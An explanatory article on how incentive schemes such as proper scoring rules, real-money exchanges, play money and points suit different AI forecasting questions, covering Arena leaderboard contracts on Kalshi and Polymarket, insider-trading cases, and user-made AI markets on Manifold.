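# Matching forecasting incentives to different kinds of AI questions

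## What an incentive scheme must do, and how AI questions differ

People forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) on betting exchanges, free public websites and research panels. Each venue has its own incentive scheme, the rule that decides what a forecaster gains or loses from a forecast. Some forecasters win cash, while others earn a website's own currency, points and a place in a ranking, or a fee for taking part. Which scheme produces reliable forecasts depends a good deal on the question, and AI questions vary widely.

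Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, lists contracts on which AI model will top a public leaderboard on a given day. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, a contract on a named model pays $1 if that model ranks first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on that day. Polymarket, a rival exchange, runs a similar market on companies. A week before the end of November 2026, its traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of holding first place at the end of the month, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

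A slower question on Metaculus, a forecasting website where users mostly compete for points, is when someone will devise, test and announce the first general AI system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2026, the median answer of about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036. On the same site, the user lbiii (2024) posted a question about near-extinction, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The forecast was 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The question is scheduled to be resolved, or decided under rules fixed in advance, in July 2100.

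### Four jobs

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. According to *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), such markets do three things: they give people a reason to reveal what they believe, give them a reason to look for information, and combine the resulting opinions. Any other incentive scheme has to do the same, and it first has to attract informed people. When it combines their opinions, it has to give more weight to those who know more.

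A scheme can do one of these jobs well and neglect the rest. A fee will bring experts to a panel but give them no particular reason to think hard. A large cash prize attracts knowledgeable people, but also people who simply like to gamble. Theory helps most with honesty, because some formulas make telling the truth the best strategy.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the score a forecaster expects from reporting P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

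Two strictly proper rules are used most in practice. For a yes/no question, let *r* be the reported probability of "yes", and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

- Brier score: (*r* − *x*)². Lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: ln *r* if the event happens, ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

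Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a laboratory will release a new model this month, but is tempted to report 90% because it would look better afterwards. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*.

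The table gives this forecaster's expected scores for several reports. In the last column, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, a rule that looks reasonable but is improper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses this rule as its cautionary example.

| Report (belief: 70%) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) | Improper rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
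| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 | 0.70 |

Under the improper rule the forecaster should exaggerate all the way to 100%.

The two proper rules, Brier and logarithmic, diverge near 0% and 100%, which matters for questions about rare disasters. Someone who believes 2% and reports 0.1% loses only about 0.0004 of Brier score in expectation, roughly a hundredth of the loss from exaggerating 70% to 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is 0.04, about a quarter of the loss from that exaggeration. A Brier-scored tournament therefore gives entrants very little reason to distinguish a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance.

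Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, also points out that propriety's guarantee covers only forecasters who are indifferent to risk and ignore the later effects of what they say. Ban's example is an expert who receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Each clue equals the true answer plus or minus the same unknown error, so anybody who sees one clue with the error added and one with it subtracted can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert speaks on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public works out the answer on Monday. If the expert waits, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce the answer on Tuesday and take the credit. An employee of an AI laboratory who expects to learn more next week may be in a similar position.

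A proper rule also does not determine whether people take part or how much effort they spend. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported a complaint that under the points system Metaculus then used, users could gain points on many questions even by being as wrong as possible. Prizes add another complication. Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, and describes this method as "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions.

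### Cash, play money, points and fees

In a cash market, observers infer a probability from the price, since traders don't state one. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes the event has a 70% chance expects to make 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 50% sells. When neither wants to trade further, observers read the price in cents as the percentage chance of the event.

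Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, call this the standard reading but caution that the link between price and belief depends on who holds which belief and how much they stake on it. In their benchmark model, the price is the average belief weighted by dollars. If a trader with $900 believes 60% and another with $100 believes 90%, the price settles at 63 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 75%. Locked capital can also keep the price of a long contract away from what anyone believes, because money tied up until resolution could have earned a return elsewhere.

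Weighting forecasts by dollars helps because people bet more when they are confident. But they also bet more when they are rich, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues observe that wealth can come from luck or from skills unrelated to prediction. Play money, a site's own currency that traders can win or lose but not freely cash out, should work better because traders get rich in it by being right repeatedly. On the play-money exchange NewsFutures, some traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. There is little evidence, however, that this improves prices. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, checked 568 film forecasts from the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange between 1999 and 2002 and found no significant improvement over the four years. They suspect that an influx of inexperienced newcomers offset whatever the veterans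 had learned.

Points differ from both kinds of money in that nobody can run out of them. A user can forecast every question on the site without giving up any other forecast, so low-stakes, dull and distant questions still get answers. But points may reward volume. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) imagines a brilliant forecaster who spends an hour on each question and a lazy one who spends ten seconds. The lazy one answers 360 questions in that hour, and if a brilliant answer earns only four times as much as a lazy one, the lazy forecaster earns 90 times as many points. Metaculus dropped those points as its main score in late 2023. It now relies partly on a peer score, the gap between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Peer scores on any question sum to zero, so forecasters can no longer count on gaining points from lazy guesses.

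Panellists receive a fee whether or not their answers prove correct. The organisers themselves choose whom to invite and how to weight and combine the answers. They rely on professional pride, or a bonus on top of the fee, to encourage effort and honesty.

The evidence is mixed on whether real money produces more accurate forecasts than play money, although many economists expected it to. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on 208 National Football League (NFL) games in the 2003 season, using the last price before noon on the day of each game. The average error was 0.436 for play money and 0.439 for real money, a negligible difference, and both markets finished in the top 1% of a contest with nearly 2,000 human entrants. Rosenbloom and Notz's 2005 follow-up, as summarised by Gruca and colleagues, also found no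 difference on team sports, but real money was more accurate on the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and on a small set of other events, including political ones. One explanation is that anyone can copy bookmakers' published odds on sport, while on other subjects better-informed traders go where they can profit. Gruca and colleagues' own comparison of 19 films found no significant difference, with the play-money forecasts slightly closer, though many of the real-money traders were students using small sums provided by the organisers. Deimer and Poblete's *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets* offers a cleaner test, because the exchange iPredict ran both kinds of contract side by side. It found no significant difference overall across 44,169 trading observations, but real money did better where both kinds of contract covered the same event.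 Cash probably helps most where information is hard to find, as it is for many AI questions, but applying the result to them is still a guess.

### Five properties of a question

If the value of cash depends on the subject, we need to distinguish questions by subject, and we can do so mostly by five properties. One is whether the question resolves at all. Kalshi's leaderboard rules specify the web page, the hour and three successive tie-breaks, which leaves little to dispute. A question about the first general AI system needs a definition that people will still accept when the question is due to be resolved. If they cannot agree that such a system exists, no scheme that depends on the outcome can reward anyone fairly.

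A long horizon, the time between a forecast and its resolution, delays payment and leaves everyone with little feedback. Metaculus warns that scores on single questions are not very informative and that only totals over many questions are. The football comparison produced 208 results in fourteen weeks, whereas a question on the arrival of AGI produces one, perhaps after a decade. Long questions are also awkward to score. "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end, so a user could game the score by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus counts every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a zero, which has the odd effect of giving small scores to people who were right early.

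Private information matters because staff at an AI company may already know a release date or have seen a model's test results. Cash would attract them, but the exchanges try to exclude them. For example, the terms of a Kalshi contract on top-ranked models, reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, forbid anyone with material non-public information to trade. Presumably no one has inside information about whether humans will go extinct by 2100.

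Questions also differ, less obviously, in how many people enjoy betting on them. Informed traders profit only if somebody takes the other side, and people who trade for fun or out of loyalty make good counterparties. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that people who traded once had the lowest returns, while those with more than 5,000 trades had the highest and supplied 79% of the volume. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model on the presidency. But in 24 little-noticed races for the House of Representatives, which together drew under $250,000, their Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of the polling site FiveThirtyEight.

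Even so, more money does not reliably make markets more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a 2025 analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets, in which PredictIt, which has low betting limits, favored the correct outcome more often than Kalshi (78% of markets) or Polymarket (67%). Crane and Strumpf, however, rank PredictIt below the uncapped markets on the national presidential race. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measure, since counting how often markets favored the correct outcome ignores the confidence each price implied.

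Sport dominates trading on Kalshi, with 43.2 million trades by the end of 2025 according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). AI questions attract much less trading. The November 2026 leaderboard markets had drawn about $1.95 million across Kalshi and Polymarket when DeFi Rate counted, while Kalshi's election markets took $338 million in about a month in 2024. For questions that nobody bets on for pleasure, a sponsor can subsidise the market by accepting an expected loss to pay traders for information.

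The last property is whether a correct forecaster can be rewarded. On extinction, as *Probability of AI caused disaster* puts it, "you can never win by betting Yes". Proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, have the same problem. If a forecaster believes extinction has probability *p* and reports *r*, but the score counts only in worlds where people survive, the expected logarithmic score is (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which is highest at *r* = 0 for any *p* below 1.

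Commenters under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued over whether this distorts Metaculus in practice. One quoted a half-joking user who recommended the lowest possible probability on extinction by 2100, since nobody would be around to mind if it proved wrong. Another replied that the temptation is negligible, because the site must survive to 2100 and the user must be alive and still care about the points, but conceded that the worry may have some force on shorter horizons. A third put the chance of all those conditions holding at about one in ten thousand. The reply is convincing about the temptation to lie on such distant questions, but the same low odds remove the reward for careful work, so the prospect of points in 2100 can hardly have motivated whatever effort went into the 2% figure. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for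 predicting another group's forecasts, is one attempt to deliver the reward sooner.

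## Monthly real-money contracts on which AI model ranks first

Monthly contracts on which AI model ranks first suit real-money markets unusually well because they resolve quickly and clearly, and many people enjoy betting on them. Other AI questions are unlikely to suit these markets better.

### The leaderboard and the contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket both settle these contracts on the text leaderboard of Arena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena). Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a chess-style rating for each model. On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, ahead of two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. An 11-point lead on such a scale means that voters would prefer Carbon to Argon about 51.6% of the time, but the contracts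 pay in full for first place regardless of the margin.

Two of Arena's settings matter to traders. The "Rank (UB)" column allows for the margin of error in the scores by ranking each model at one plus the number of models that beat it by a statistically clear margin, so several models can share first place. "Style control" corrects for voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers. The main monthly contracts now use the ranking without this correction. In December 2025, Polymarket also ran a smaller market with the correction switched on. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, reproduces that market's rules.

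Traders can trade Kalshi's contracts on named models in one-cent steps until the 10 a.m. check. Kalshi ignores later revisions to the leaderboard and pays winners by the following day unless it reviews the outcome. The rules set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each trader, the size at which an exchange may start asking a trader questions. On Polymarket, a company's contract wins if any of its models finishes first. A trader who bought 1,000 shares of Polymarket's Google contract at November's price of 97.25 cents would have paid $972.50 to gain $27.50 if Google still led a week later.

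Kalshi has also written rules for a company contract, *TOPAI*, which pays if the company leads on any day before a deadline. The three sets of rules differ most in how they handle ties.

| Contract | What a trader picks | When the exchange checks (Eastern time) | If models tie on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi *TOPMODEL* | One model | 10 a.m. on the date | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
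| Kalshi *TOPAI* | A company | 10 a.m. every day before the date | Nobody wins that day |
| Polymarket monthly | A company | Noon on the date | Higher score wins, including hidden decimals, then alphabetical order |

### One leaderboard, different winners

In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but every contract on Kalshi lost because none of the three models Kalshi had listed finished first. A trader who foresaw Google's win had no winning contract to buy on Kalshi. The same thing happened on Kalshi in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket.

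This happens because AI companies release models faster than an exchange lists contracts on them. Polymarket's own named-model contracts handle this with an "Other" option. Under the rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*, Polymarket adds no models after the market opens, and any unlisted model counts as "Other". One of the options therefore always wins, but a high price on "Other" is little help in predicting which model will rank first.

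The exchanges could disagree even if both had listed every model. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on 31 December Carbon shares first rank with an Anthropic model but has the higher score. Under the contracts' rules, Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract on Carbon pays, but a *TOPAI* contract on Google does not pay for that day. If Arena then updates the page and the Anthropic model has the higher score at noon, Polymarket's rules require it to pay the people who bet on Anthropic.

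Anyone reading these prices as forecasts therefore has to know which contract they belong to. DeFi Rate warns that adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models does not give Anthropic's chance of winning, since Anthropic may win with a model Kalshi has not listed.

Prices within a single market can also sum to more than $1. Robinhood's *Top AI this week*, a page for a contract resolving on 23 May 2026, showed Claude at 97 cents, ChatGPT and Gemini at 3 cents each, and two outsiders at 1 cent each. Together the five contracts cost $1.05, though only one can pay $1. Scaling all five prices down in proportion gives Claude 92% instead of 97%, which more than doubles its chance of losing. Because the minimum price is one cent, even hopeless candidates add to the total, so proportional scaling may take too much off the favourite. Although a price near 100% is a good guide to who is likely to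 win, it gives a poor estimate of the chance of an upset.

### How much people trade, and on what

Polymarket has attracted far more money than Kalshi in every month that DeFi Rate lists. The table gives a selection.

| Contract month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | $4.7 million | gemini-2.5-pro | $279,000 |
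| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | gemini-3-pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.2 million |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $21.1 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.4 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None listed | $1.7 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | claude-opus-5-max | $155,000 |
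| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None listed | $97,000 |

DeFi Rate, a trade site, takes these numbers from the exchanges' data feeds. Accrue, which also tracks Polymarket, lists the same totals for October and November 2025, $4.7 million and $7.5 million. For December, PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists $31.1 million, about $5 million less than DeFi Rate. On either count, trading peaked in December and then fell. By October 2026 it was back to roughly the level of a year earlier.

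The two exchanges' columns are not strictly comparable. The Kalshi figures count every contract at its $1 face value, even if it sold for two cents, while the Polymarket figures are Polymarket's own reported totals. The totals also don't measure a single month's trading. Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) shows that the June market was open 106 days before it resolved. Its total was $8.0 million when Accrue recorded it and $22.3 million at the end. December's total may be larger partly because the contract was also the end-of-year market, which people had reason to trade for longer.

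A surprising share of the money went on companies with almost no chance of ranking first. Microsoft accounted for $8.7 million of PolymarketScan's $31.1 million for December 2025, and the French company Mistral for $2.7 million of November's $7.5 million. Some of this money probably came from traders collecting tiny, nearly safe returns. In the style-controlled December market, Struct lists a trader who paid about $420 for "no" shares at 99.9 cents, for a profit of 42 cents. Such a trade is more like a short loan than a forecast, so it adds to the volume without adding much information.

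Narrower questions draw very little money. Forty-seven traders had exchanged $2,239 on whether one Claude model would rank first on 8 May 2026 when Struct recorded the contract. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* showed no volume on whether any model would reach an Arena score of 1,650 by the end of 2026, although that question bears more directly on the pace of progress. The same page showed $338,700 on whether OpenAI would lead at the end of April.

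### Are the prices accurate, and does anyone need them?

Dan Schwarz's article in the magazine Asterisk (2026) is the broadest study of whether today's large cash markets produce useful forecasts. Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market and was chief technology officer of Metaculus. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to human traders.

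Schwarz collected all markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from 1 January 2024 to 8 March 2026, along with a sample of older Kalshi markets. He removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and similar categories, which cut the set from about 194,000 markets to 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's tools to select 6,797 markets that could be useful to somebody if their prices were accurate. Of these, 5,703 had resolved, and he compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. He used the Brier score and a measure of calibration, which is how closely prices match the frequency of events, so that events priced at 70% should happen about 70% of the time.

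Among markets that lasted 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, with experts arriving later, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since.

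Heavy trading may still make contracts on the top AI model more accurate. Weekly contracts clearly belong in the short group, but Polymarket's June contract was open for more than three months, so it belongs in the group where volume did predict accuracy. Schwarz's result also comes from comparing different markets, and busy markets differ from quiet ones in many ways besides volume.

He counts dozens of markets on which laboratory will have the top model, with $25 million in volume. DeFi Rate's totals for the Polymarket contracts from August 2025 to February 2026 alone come to about $110 million, so his filters probably left out many of these contracts. He gives no separate accuracy figure for the AI markets. He also found too few matching questions to compare real-money markets with Metaculus or Manifold, a play-money site.

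Only a handful of prices remain. In late April 2026, Orrery showed Anthropic at 91 cents to lead at the end of the month. Anthropic did, giving a Brier score of 0.008. A Struct page captured before the June contract resolved had Anthropic at 89%, and Anthropic won again, giving a score of 0.012. Both scores are excellent, but the task was easy because the winning company changed only twice in the fifteen months from August 2025 to October 2026, from Google to Anthropic in February and back to Google in October. A person who named the previous month's winner each time would have been right 12 times out of 14. To show that real money improves the forecasts, one would have to check whether prices moved towards the new winner before those two changes, and how early.

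Schwarz's main objection is that these markets are not very useful. He writes that AI experts do not consider Arena a credible measure, because it relies on votes instead of objective scores on tasks. He cannot imagine that a person choosing a model, a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn much from the markets. The 51.6% figure supports him, since a model can win the contract while being barely distinguishable from the runner-up. In the exchanges' defence, anyone can look up the result of the votes, while a contract on which model is best for business would end in a dispute. The exchanges have put ease of settlement ahead of usefulness, but a better benchmark could provide both. Schwarz thinks it plausible that demand will eventually produce higher-quality markets.

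### People who already know the answer

Some traders in similar contracts, on model release dates, may not be forecasting. In the week before 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as Rocket Drew reported in The Information.

OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company has not named the employee or described the trades, so nothing connects this person with the GPT-5.2 accounts. Polymarket's public ledger lists traders by wallet address, not by name. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched the ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI since March 2023.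 It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on each wallet's age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the correct outcome.

This is good evidence that somebody had inside information, but the count of 77 is uncertain. A new wallet with a large winning bet could belong to an employee, an employee's friend, a lucky stranger or someone copying the others. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) notes that some trading bots look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert their users to bet in the same markets.

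Exchanges, employers and prosecutors have all tried to stop such trades. In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). The last rule matters for AI because a manager who has bet on a release date may be able to move it. In February Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,397.58 and suspended him for two years, and it said it had opened 200 insider-trading investigations in the past year (Fortune, 2026). Employers were slower to act. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception and had updated its policy shortly before the dismissal.

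The criminal case closest to the AI industry involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, though his alleged bets were on internet searches, not AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo looked up Google's annual list of the most-searched people for 2025 before it was published, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December, and made about $1.2 million. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that one of his winning bets was on the singer D4vd to come first, which traders then considered almost impossible. Google said that the tool he used was available to all its employees, so thousands of people could have placed the same bets.

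Police arrested Spagnuolo in New York on 27 May 2026. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued him the same day, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). On 2 September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports their argument that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers. They also argue that the United States has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who used a non-American platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. The motion appears to still be pending.

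Courts may first settle the question about swaps in a parallel case. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that he had helped to plan. They argue that contracts on the capture "are inherently economic" and therefore swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). In October a Manhattan judge was considering whether the bet amounted to insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). If the courts decide that such bets are not swaps, the law will probably offer less protection against AI employees who bet on release dates, and preventing those bets will depend more on exchanges and employers.

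### What insiders do to a price

Some economists would let insiders trade. An employee who buys at 20 cents because they know the release is on Thursday makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who reads it, including people who never bet. Few employees would reveal a release date to earn points.

The first argument against insider trading in these markets is that the chance of profit gives employees a reason to break their duty to keep the secret. The public benefit may also be small, because learning about a model's release two days early changes few decisions. Schwarz describes such markets as making private information public rather than producing new information. He adds that the right insiders probably have decisively better information on most short-term questions. They profit at the expense of the people they trade against, who may stop trading once they realise this.

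A simple model shows how that happens. For anyone to trade immediately, somebody must already have offered to buy and sell. A market maker does this routinely, buying at one price, the bid, and selling at a higher one, the ask. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases an AI model this month, and the market maker thinks the chance is 50%. A share *a* of traders know the answer, so they buy if it is "yes" and sell if it is "no". The rest buy or sell at random.

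If the answer is "yes", the next trader buys with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, which equals (1 + *a*)/2. If the answer is "no", only the uninformed buy, with probability (1 − *a*)/2. The two answers were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the market maker should put the chance of "yes" at (1 + *a*)/2. That is the lowest break-even ask. By the same reasoning, the highest break-even bid is (1 − *a*)/2, so the spread between them is *a*.

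With 10% insiders, the bid is 45 cents and the ask is 55. Out of 100 traders, 90 are uninformed. About 45 of them buy, each paying 5 cents more than the contract is worth on average, which earns the market maker $2.25. Averaged over both possible answers, about 5 of the 10 insiders also buy, and each wins 45 cents from the market maker, or $2.25 in total. The market maker breaks even, and the uninformed traders pay for the insiders' winnings through the spread.

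They get a better price in return. Each purchase raises the market maker's estimate and each sale lowers it, by more when a larger share of traders are insiders. If 1% of traders know the answer, it takes 110 more purchases than sales to move the price from 50% to 90%. If 10% know, it takes 11, and if half know, it takes 2.

But the uninformed traders can leave. If half of the 90 do, the same 10 insiders make up 18% of those remaining, and the spread widens from 10 cents to 18. That makes trading more expensive for everyone still there and gives more of them a reason to leave. If only insiders remain, the bid falls to zero, the ask rises to $1 and nobody can profit from trading.

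The model leaves out fees, competition and traders who are well informed but not insiders, so real spreads will differ. It does suggest that insiders widen the spread most when the outcome is most uncertain, which is also when a forecast is most useful. When the market maker already puts the chance at 97% and 10% of traders are insiders, the bid is about 96.4 cents and the ask about 97.5, a spread of little more than a cent. Insiders were therefore a small problem for the November leaderboard contract, which was priced about that high a week before the end.

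Release dates are probably more exposed to insider trading than leaderboard positions. Many employees may know when a model will launch, but its rank depends partly on how people outside the company vote and what rival companies release. An employee with early test results has an advantage over outsiders but still has to forecast those votes and releases.

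## Manifold's user-made AI markets and the breadth of play money

Users can create markets on Manifold, a play-money site, for AI questions that Kalshi and Polymarket do not list, and strangers can be trading on them within minutes. The user writes the question, picks a closing date and pays a fee in mana, the site's currency. The fee was 100 mana in 2022, according to *Market details*, an early guide to the site, and now depends on the type of question. The same user normally declares the answer once the outcome is clear. At the launch, Manifold's founders called this "a crazy new twist on prediction markets" and admitted that a creator might be dishonest.

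Manifold puts the whole creation cost into a pool. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, uses the pool to trade with anyone. Traders who move the price towards the correct answer win mana from the pool. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* explains that the creator recovers whatever is left, which is less the closer the final price is to the correct answer. Every creator therefore subsidises a small market in exchange for information.

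The first traders in a Manifold market are often rewarded for trivial information. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reconstructed trading on Manifold from its public order records. Its main comparison sample has 6,272 markets about events outside the creator's own life, such as elections and technology releases. Of these, 90% opened at the default price of 50%, but only 42% resolved "yes". Traders lowered the price by an average of 4.5 percentage points in the first day, which takes no special knowledge of the subject.

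Manifold also subsidizes markets. According to its *Guidance for running a market*, for each of the first 50 traders, Manifold adds 20 mana to the pool and gives the creator 5 mana. This rewards creators for asking questions that many people want to answer, whether or not the answers are useful.

### What an exchange requires

On the cash exchanges, users can only suggest questions. Polymarket's *Suggesting Markets* asks them to supply the possible outcomes, the rules and the sources that will settle the question. Kalshi's *Where do markets come from?* says that a contracts team checks, among other things, that the risk of manipulation is low and that the outcome has a reliable source. Kalshi then notifies the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and may list the contract unless the commission steps in first (O'Boyle, 2025). *The Right to Ask a Question* explains that exchanges keep this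 control because a regulated exchange bears some legal responsibility for every contract it lists.

An approved contract still needs bettors. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, the sort of question forecasting researchers had long asked for. The contracts averaged $8,000 of trading each, according to Schwarz's article in Asterisk. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, which they did. An exchange that earns its money from trading has little reason to keep listing contracts that trade so little.

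### Thousands of AI questions, most of them small

A forum post from August 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, counted 4,215 resolved yes/no markets with the tag "AI". The count leaves out markets that had fewer than three traders or lasted under a week, which made up about a third of all resolved yes/no markets on the site. If the same share of AI markets was left out, users have settled around 6,300 yes/no questions on AI. That estimate excludes open questions and those with more than two possible answers.

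Schwarz found only dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. His filters left some out, which overstates the gap with Manifold, but the gap is still large. Schwarz started from about 194,000 markets on all subjects, almost exactly as many as Manifold's users created between 2021 and October 2026. But an exchange can reuse one template with different names and numbers, as O'Boyle describes for football statistics, which adds thousands of contracts without adding subjects.

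Most Manifold markets are small. In the main sample of Chen and colleagues, the median market had 12 traders besides its creator, and they spent about 1,500 mana on shares in total. AI markets are probably similar. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists one user's markets, including one on whether Anthropic's Pro plan would include its coding tool on 1 June, which drew 53 traders. Only 15 traded on whether anyone would get past the safety training of ("jailbreak") OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b model before 6 September, and 17 traded on whether Manifold would correct a typo in its FAQ.

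A few AI markets are much larger. By June 2026, 248 people had traded about 62,000 mana on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, in which the user mr_mino collected more than thirty yes/no questions. One was whether any model would score 80% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The top score had been 18.8% in December 2025, but by June traders put the chance of reaching 80% at 98.9%. They gave a 96% chance that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, would measure a "time horizon" above 20 hours, meaning a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. Other questions were whether the leading companies would agree to stop advancing capabilities for at least a month, and whether three or more countries would sign a binding AI treaty.

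These questions tell a reader far more about the pace and control of AI than first place on Arena does.

### One person decides the answer

The same market illustrates what traders accept when the creator is also the judge. mr_mino promised to settle ambiguities by "best judgement". One question was whether there would be a significant advance in "continual learning", which required a model to remember facts or skills over a long period as a human does. A trader who had seen a new benchmark for this asked how high a score would count, since the rules gave no number. Another question was whether at least three people would go on hunger strike against AI. Nearly six months after trading began, someone had to ask whether all three had to take part in the same strike. (They did.)

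A third question asked whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain free to use. mr_mino believed it was still free until a trader pointed out that free users had lost access when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. mr_mino then noticed that they were using a paid account and resolved the question to "no". The trader replied that cancelling the question would be fairer, because a model that wasn't free in January could not "remain" free. mr_mino kept the "no". Both readings are defensible, and the payout depended on one person's choice between them.

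Creators may also bet in markets that they will later resolve, and Chen and colleagues found that 60% did. If many of them abused this, their purchases should win more often than other people's. In markets on outside events, creators' purchases won 0.9 percentage points less often than other people's in the same market, which is within the margin of error. Dishonest resolution therefore seems to be rare, or at least rarely profitable. The comparison cannot detect honest rulings on badly worded questions, which are probably the more common problem. Manifold's moderators can overturn a creator's decision, but they do so only in exceptional cases.

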